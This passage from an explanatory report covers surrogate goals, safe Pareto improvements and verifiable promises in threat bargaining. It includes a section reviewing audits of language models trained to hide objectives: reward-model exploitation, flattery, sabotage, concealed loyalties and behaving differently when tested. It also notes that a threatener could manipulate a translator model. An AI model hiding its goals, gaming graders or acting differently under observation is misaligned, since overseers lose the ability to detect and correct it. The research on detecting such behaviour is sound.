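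The inspector should examine the translation most closely, because the translator decides which ordinary threat the burned money stands for. This was easy in the experiment, since the scenario usually described what the threatener could do and at what cost. In practice, $100 might pay for advertisements that do $400 of damage or for leaflets that do $20. An owner who wants the agent to resist threats could leave the responding model unchanged and tell the translator to choose weak ones. The responding model would then refuse to give in, as it normally would when a threat is weak.

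Oesterheld and colleagues mention cases where the right translation is unclear even to an honest owner. An ordinary threat might draw in a third party who has no reason to care about burned money. Or the target might be able to reduce the harm from an ordinary threat, for example by answering hostile advertisements with favourable ones, but have no similar way to reduce the loss from burned money.

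The threatener also needs to know exactly what counts as a surrogate threat. The detection prompt covers only banknotes that belong to the threatener, so a threat to burn valuable paintings wouldn't qualify. Some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to some pointless threats until the researchers clarified the wording.

Finally, the inspector has to confirm that the responding model sees only the translation, because a leftover phrase such as "instead of burning the money" could reveal the surrogate. A log of everything the model received would be enough to check this for each test.

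Disclosing the procedure is risky for the owner because the threatener's message passes through the detector and the translator. A threatener who has read the prompts could write a message that leads the translator to describe a much worse threat. The owner may therefore prefer to show the prompts to an inspector both sides trust.

### Inspecting a prompt or a fine-tuned model

Of the three methods, the single prompt is the easiest to read but predicts the model's behaviour least well. It states the surrogate goal in plain English, so a rival could check the wording in a minute. But it also tells the model that a surrogate goal is one that "one wouldn't otherwise care about". This implies that refusing will cause no real harm, so the model may refuse more often. The squared differences don't show whether this caused the mismatch, but a threatener who had read only the prompt would have expected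 a much closer match than the researchers found.

Fine-tuning has the opposite problem. It matched best but leaves no rule an outsider can read. The model's written reasoning may not help either. In two of the three fine-tuned versions, the training responses never mentioned surrogate goals, so the model learned to answer a threat to burn money as if it were an ordinary threat. An inspector reading this reasoning might think the model had misunderstood the question.

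The training examples are easier to interpret. An inspector can read them and confirm that each surrogate threat has the right response and that the proportion of concessions is correct. The inspector would still need proof that the owner trained the model on all of these examples and nothing else.

### What no inspection of these agents would show

The models in the experiment only gave advice. Even if their answers matched perfectly, David could ignore the advice to pay for the listing, since he loses nothing if ScamCo burns its money. ScamCo could rely on the surrogate goal only if the model had the authority to pay and David couldn't stop it.

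The models also read short descriptions of threats, and an agent that negotiates for a week and controls a bank account may behave differently. The researchers prepared versions in which the threatener was subtle or aggressive, or argued that the target should care about burned money, but the reported results don't include these versions. A threatener would want to test them, since real threats rarely come in standard wording. The threatener would also want hardware attestation or something similar to show that the owner is still running the procedure the threatener inspected.

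### Newer tests of how models reason about these ideas

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since begun tests on a different question: whether models understand safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and avoid ruling them out. Its *Summer Update 2026* mentions initial tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely prevent an SPI later, and a benchmark of how well they understand SPIs. A guide to this work, *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow and gives a rough idea of what counts as a clear mistake.

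The planned tests cover mistakes such as misjudging whether something is an SPI, rejecting one because of confusion about the other side's incentives, and making a commitment in a high-stakes negotiation without looking for alternatives. DiGiovanni reports from experience that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material.

This matters for credibility because the threatener may also be an AI. A threatener that doesn't understand why surrogate threats work would still threaten the original goal, even if the target supplied excellent evidence. Researchers could test this by putting a model in ScamCo's position, showing it the prompt, the three-step procedure or a set of test results, and recording which threat it chooses.

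### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Researchers have done much more work on finding goals that a model's developer has hidden. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

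*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and most had learned not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many different openings for the target model to continue, and needed no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity raised the average from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the same tools did slightly worse than conversation alone.

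Part of the problem was that the investigator, a fairly small model, used its tools badly and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when it had relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this gap may narrow as investigators become more capable, so the results don't show that access to a model's weights is useless, only that an investigator with such access still needs to know where to look.

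The value of internal access also depends on the behaviour being checked. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of medical models with planted biases, internal tools helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find. Auditors without internal access did much better with models that often mentioned their bias. This suggests that a fine-tuned agent that discusses its surrogate goal in its reasoning would be easier to check than one that reasons as though every threat were ordinary.

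Audits work better when nobody has trained the model to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor and an automated assistant a set of models that included three trained to sabotage Anthropic. The audit identified all three and didn't flag either of the two harmless models.

### From finding a goal to confirming one

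A threatener who hears about a surrogate goal has an easier task than these auditors, because the principal has already named the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but finding the right hypothesis among many is hard. Results from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* are consistent with this. One of its agents found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. Another builds tests of a model's behaviour, 88% of which measured what they should.

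However, a goal can be hard to confirm even when it has been named. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a concealed loyalty. Even auditors who knew exactly what to confirm needed an untrained model for comparison. Checking the training data worked better.

Auditors in these studies usually only had to say whether a behaviour was present, but a threatener has to know how strong the surrogate goal is, since a few percentage points in the concession rate can determine which threat serves it better. None of the audits measured anything that precisely.

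The models in most of these studies concealed a goal they had, whereas a bluffing agent displays a goal it doesn't have. Auditors' success at finding concealed goals therefore doesn't show that they would notice an agent that gives in only when it recognises a test.

The threatener must also rule out a hidden rule that overrides the surrogate goal, which is the same problem the auditors face. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has a rule that stays inactive during tests but makes it refuse the real threat. If an audit detects such rules as often as the best tool in *AuditBench* detected hidden behaviours, and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 10%. In the half-cost example, the threatener switches to the surrogate threat only if the probability is below about 6%, so the audit would have to detect about three in four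 hidden rules.

These findings bear on the Center on Long-Term Risk's open question of whether, under full delegation, counterparts could check only the change of goals. Confirming that the modification is there may be fairly simple, but ruling out anything else remains difficult.

A sincere principal wants the threatener to succeed at both tasks and can help by handing over the unmodified model, the complete training examples and the full prompts, which outside auditors often lack. The audits suggest that if it can share only some of this, training data may help more than the model's weights.

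## Promises that can be checked after the event

An outsider can roughly test an AI agent's goals by running it through thousands of staged threats, but nobody can do that with a government cabinet or a family firm. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore let the parties keep their own preferences and instead make ex post verifiable promises, which anyone can check by watching what the parties do.

### The seaway dispute

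In their main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Part of it lies in each country's established territory, but most of it is unclaimed. Each country chooses whether to claim the full seaway or only the disputed part, and whether to send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. The payoffs are as follows, with the row country's first:

| | Full, announcement | Full, navy | Part, announcement | Part, navy |
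|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full, announcement** | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Full, navy** | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Part, announcement** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Part, navy** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

A country that claims the other's territory on its own provokes international outrage and gets −10. Announcing a claim to the disputed part is better than either full claim, whatever the other country does, so neither country will claim the full seaway. The remaining four outcomes, at the bottom right, form a game of Chicken. A country that uses its navy beats one that only announces a claim. If both announce claims, they end up with joint control, and if both use their navies, they go to war.

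Suppose each country expects to win and get 5. No outcome gives them more than 7 in total, so they can't agree on a fixed settlement. They can still agree to settle the dispute through a token game, in which the moves are only words on paper:

1. Each country privately writes "announcement" or "navy", and both reveal their papers together.
2. For each pair of papers, the agreement specifies a lottery over real outcomes. A public random draw picks one.
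3. Both countries carry out the outcome drawn.

| Papers | Payoffs in the real dispute | Lottery | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 20% joint control of the disputed part, 40% the row country's navy takes the full seaway, 40% the column country's does | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Row "navy", column "announcement" | 5, 0 | 2/3 the row country's navy takes the full seaway, 1/3 the column country's does | 5, 2 |
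| Row "announcement", column "navy" | 0, 5 | The same with the countries reversed | 2, 5 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | 50% joint control of the disputed part, 50% war over it | −4, −4 |

The improvement comes from outcomes that the countries would normally avoid. If both claim the full seaway and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1, for a total of 7, compared with 5 for a one-sided victory over the disputed part. In the second row of the table, the row country gets 2/3 × 8 − 1/3 = 5 on average, and the column country gets 8/3 − 2/3 = 2.

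Each token payoff equals 0.6*v* + 2, where *v* is the payoff in the real dispute. This is higher than *v* when *v* is below 5 and equal to *v* at 5, the most either country could normally get. Both countries therefore do at least as well on average, whichever of the four outcomes would have occurred.

The formula also preserves their incentives, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which choice is better. In the real dispute, a country does better to send its navy if it thinks the chance that the other will send theirs is less than 3 in 13 (about 23%), and the same threshold applies to writing "navy".

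The 2025 preprint by Sauerberg and Oesterheld gives −5.5 for two navies, using a lottery with a 5/8 chance of war. The formula instead gives 0.6 × (−10) + 2 = −4, and the version published in 2026 has −4 and the even lottery. With −5.5, the threshold would fall to about 19%, so a country might back down on paper when it would have sent its navy in reality.

### Why the agreement still includes war

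If both countries write "navy", they have to fight a real war half the time. If joint control replaced that war and gave each country 2, both would write "navy". Writing "navy" would then earn a country 5 instead of 3.2 against "announcement", and writing "announcement" would earn it no more than writing "navy" against "navy". A country that would have won 5 in the real dispute would therefore get 2.

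In a token game, the parties act on their own preferences, so a clash deters them only if it actually harms them. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because the outcome that deters the agent doesn't harm its principal.

An advantage of the remaining harm is that it removes a reason to become tougher. The merchant in the caravan example wanted his guards to resist because a clash with unarmed bandits did him no harm. In the token game, however, a more stubborn negotiator gains and loses in the same proportions as in the real dispute.

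The agreement may still encourage countries to start disputes. If each country sends its navy 3 times in 13, it expects about 1.5 from the real dispute and 2.9 from the token game. A country with an alternative worth 2 would have stayed out without the agreement, but now has a reason to get involved.

### Who enforces the promise

Observers can easily check the papers, the draw and the movements of ships. If the countries can't meet, each can publish a cryptographic commitment to its choice before either reveals its choice. They can produce the random draw by each committing to a string of bits, then revealing the two strings and combining them. Neither can control the result if the other chose its bits at random.

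Observers can detect a breach, but someone still has to make it unattractive. Suppose the lottery tells one country to announce a full claim while the other's navy takes the seaway. The first country gets −1 if it obeys. If it claims only the disputed part, the other country faces the outrage and the country that cheated gets 10. A neutral party could hold a deposit from each country and keep it after a breach. Since cheating gains a country 11, the deposit would have to be worth more than that, over twice what a country could win in the ordinary dispute.

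That deposit is also large enough to outweigh the temptation to stay home when the lottery draws war, since a country that only announces its claim gets 0 instead of −10. But when the lottery draws war, both countries want to cancel the war, and parties to a contract can normally release each other. If they expect to do so, writing "navy" is no longer dangerous and the token game stops matching the real one. To prevent this, the deposit holder would need firm instructions to keep both deposits unless the war took place, and a respectable institution is unlikely to accept that job.

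Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention legal contracts and reputation as ways to enforce such promises. They think almost any outside enforcement requires that someone can check afterward whether the promise was kept. A judge can much more easily establish where a ship went than what its government wanted.

However, countries often have no court that can make them keep their promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites a standard view in international relations that wars are hard to avoid indefinitely mainly because nothing reliably holds countries to peace agreements. Reputation may be the only thing left to enforce a promise, and it is weakest when one large dispute matters more than all later ones.

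### Promising not to do something

A party can also give up certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In their example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob expects this, so he insists on a simple contract, which limits the damage but makes the deal less valuable to both. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a complicated contract. Each player's payoff is then exactly 1 higher for every combination of low, medium and high demands.

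Alice could make the promise in front of their friends. If both sides' demands stay the same, breaking it would gain her between 1 and 3, so she has to lose more than that from their friends' disapproval.

With the published payoffs, Bob is indifferent between a simple and a complicated contract once Alice gives up loopholes, so he needs a small extra reason to choose the complicated one. If he still insists on a simple contract, Alice's payoff is 1 lower than if she had promised nothing.

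Alice can disarm without Bob's signature, so this method is useful when Bob won't cooperate. But checking whether a proposed disarmament is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and deciding whether any suitable disarmament exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

### Acting on a revealed default

Sometimes a party can promise to replace its default action with another and show what the default would have been. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player who plans to copy a public figure or follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. Others can later look up what the figure did or the paper recommended, and check that the player made the promised substitution.

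A target could use this method to imitate a surrogate goal. Suppose the business owner threatened with hostile advertisements is known to follow a trade association's published advice. He promises to ask the association how to respond to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements, and to respond the same way if the rival threatens to burn $100 instead. The rival can check the owner's response against the advice without having to sign anything or know what the owner values.

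The promise still needs enforcement. If the association advises him to leave the market, he would lose $150 by leaving and nothing by refusing, because the rival would only burn its own money. He would therefore have to put up a deposit of more than $150. The association must also give the same advice it would have given for a real advertising threat, which is less likely if it knows why he is asking.

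Deciding whether a one-sided substitution of this kind can produce an SPI is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult as finding a disarmament. The problem is easy if every party can reveal its default and they agree on the substitutions. An SPI then exists whenever at least one possible default outcome could be improved for one party without making another worse off.

The two countries could then replace war with joint control and leave the other three outcomes unchanged. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* suggests a replacement closer to the original conflict, a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. But, as with the caravan, either replacement is safe only if the countries chose their defaults without expecting a replacement.

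### What a token game still takes for granted

Nobody has to verify a change of preferences in a token game, but the parties still need to know the preferences they already have. The lottery in the seaway example is worth 5 to a victorious country only because that country values taking the full seaway at 8. If the true value were 7, the lottery would be worth about 4.3, which is less than an ordinary victory is worth.

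A country can exploit this by lying. If it values the full seaway at 8 but claims 7, it can argue that, to be no worse off, it needs a 3/4 chance of taking the seaway after a victory instead of 2/3. Its average payoff would then be 5.75, and the loser's would fall from 2 to 1.25. Past behaviour may reveal such a lie, but watching the draw won't.

The guarantee also depends on the countries writing down what they would actually have done. In theory they should, because the incentives are the same. But ministers who would hesitate to send sailors into danger may find it easier to write "navy" on paper, especially if they don't quite believe that the war will follow. If two countries that would have settled for joint control both do this, each gets −4 instead of 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players treat equivalent games alike, but don't test this on people.

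Even if they do, the guarantee holds only on average. A country that writes "navy" against an announcement has a one in three chance of ending up with −1, when it would have been sure of 5 in the real dispute. A government may struggle to defend this to its voters, even if the lottery was fair.

### Why ordinary threats are harder

The token game in the seaway dispute works because the countries can do something valuable together that neither would do alone. Many threats offer no such opportunity. Suppose the market is worth $100 to the rival. There are three possible results:

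| | Owner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The owner gives in | −150 | 100 |
| The owner refuses and the rival runs the advertisements | −400 | −100 |

No change can improve either of the first two results for one side without hurting the other, so a token game must leave both unchanged. But if a formula that multiplies payoffs by one constant and adds another leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged. The owner would still lose $400 after a refusal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game has no token-game SPI of this kind if two or more different default results cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because it changes only the last result, and only for the owner.

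In their follow-up of November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the parties pay each other. This helps the owner, because leaving the market costs him $50 more than it gains the rival. The owner and the rival could agree that he concedes by paying the rival $100 instead of leaving. After a refusal, the rival would pay the owner about $27 and run the advertisements with a probability of about 73%. The owner's loss after a refusal would fall from $400 to $267, and the rival would do as well as before in every case.

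If the owner gives in seven times out of ten, his expected loss per threat falls from $225 to $150. With a surrogate goal that the rival believes in, the loss would be $105. The payments also depend on how much the market is worth to the rival. If the market were worth more to the rival than to the owner, this method could benefit only the rival.

The follow-up also describes a way to avoid destruction altogether. In the version of Chicken where a collision leaves each player with −9, every other outcome gives the players 6 in total, so neither a token game nor payments between them can help. They can instead promise never to collide and sell an outsider the right to collect 24 if both write "dare". Each player would then receive a safe payoff of 3 and pay 12, ending with −9, as after a real collision. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 2/3 on average, and the players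 split the price.

The buyer must have no influence over the players, and the players must not commit to a strategy before the sale. An escrow agent also keeps the price secret until they have played, because the price would reveal what the buyer expects them to do. But in the case of a threat, splitting the proceeds equally would give the threatener half, which would make threats more profitable and violate Baumann's condition of threatener-neutrality.

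### Disputes where both sides could sign

Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't consider one-sided token games, because a commitment to act on the result makes little sense if the other side doesn't take part. To take part, a threatener would have to identify itself, state its demand and accept penalties for breaking the agreement. Few blackmailers would do that, and courts won't enforce a contract to carry out extortion. Even the business example, in which rivals agree that one of them will leave a market, is doubtful, because competition law in many countries forbids such agreements.

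Building a new enforcer wouldn't necessarily help. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests giving an arbitrator for AI systems minimal rules against aggression, so that nobody can use it for extortion. A smart contract would pay out whatever the purpose of the payment, but it controls only the assets placed in it, so it can't make a navy sail or a firm close its shop.

The best candidates are disputes where both sides have legitimate claims and lawful ways to hurt each other. An employer and a union could sign an agreement about how to resolve a wage dispute, and a court could enforce the payments it requires. Two companies could do the same during a contract negotiation. Countries could use treaties for border disputes. For climate talks, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* suggests that countries could pass bills that bind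 them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms. In each case, there must still be some joint gain that the parties' default bargaining would miss.

### When to change a goal and when to make a promise

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the methods on 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. The players change their goals by joint agreement, as the two parliaments do in the desert example.

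| Method | Games with an SPI | Of those, games where both sides prefer the same SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Token game | 9% | 54% |
| Token game with payments | 46% | 11% |
| Changed goals | 6% | 97% |
| Changed goals with payments | 12% | 39% |

Token games with payments are available much more often, but in 71% of the games they improve, only one side can gain. When changed goals can help, the two sides nearly always have the same first choice, so they have less to bargain over. Random payoffs don't resemble typical threats, and nobody designed a harmless target for these games. The table therefore shows how flexible the methods are, but not how well they would work against extortion.

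For a real dispute, the choice depends mainly on who decides and whether the other side will cooperate:

| Circumstances | More suitable method |
|---|---|
| An AI agent makes the decision, and the threatener can inspect it | Change the agent's goal |
| The threatener won't sign anything, but will look at evidence | Change the agent's goal, or act on a default that the threatener can look up |
| People with a stake in the outcome make the decision, and both sides will sign | Agree on a token game, with payments if possible |
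| One avoidable action causes most of the mistrust | Give up that action |
| Neither side can inspect the other or enforce a contract | Neither method, unless reputation is strong enough |

A token game also lets the parties keep their reasoning private, so it avoids the risk that transparency makes aggressive commitments more attractive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes this risk.

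A principal who chooses a surrogate goal may still need to make a promise about his own actions, because inspecting the agent doesn't stop him from overruling it. The business owner can promise not to interfere, and anyone can see whether the business leaves after the agent agrees to go. Staying would save him $150, so for the promise to be credible, he would have to forfeit more than that if he broke it.
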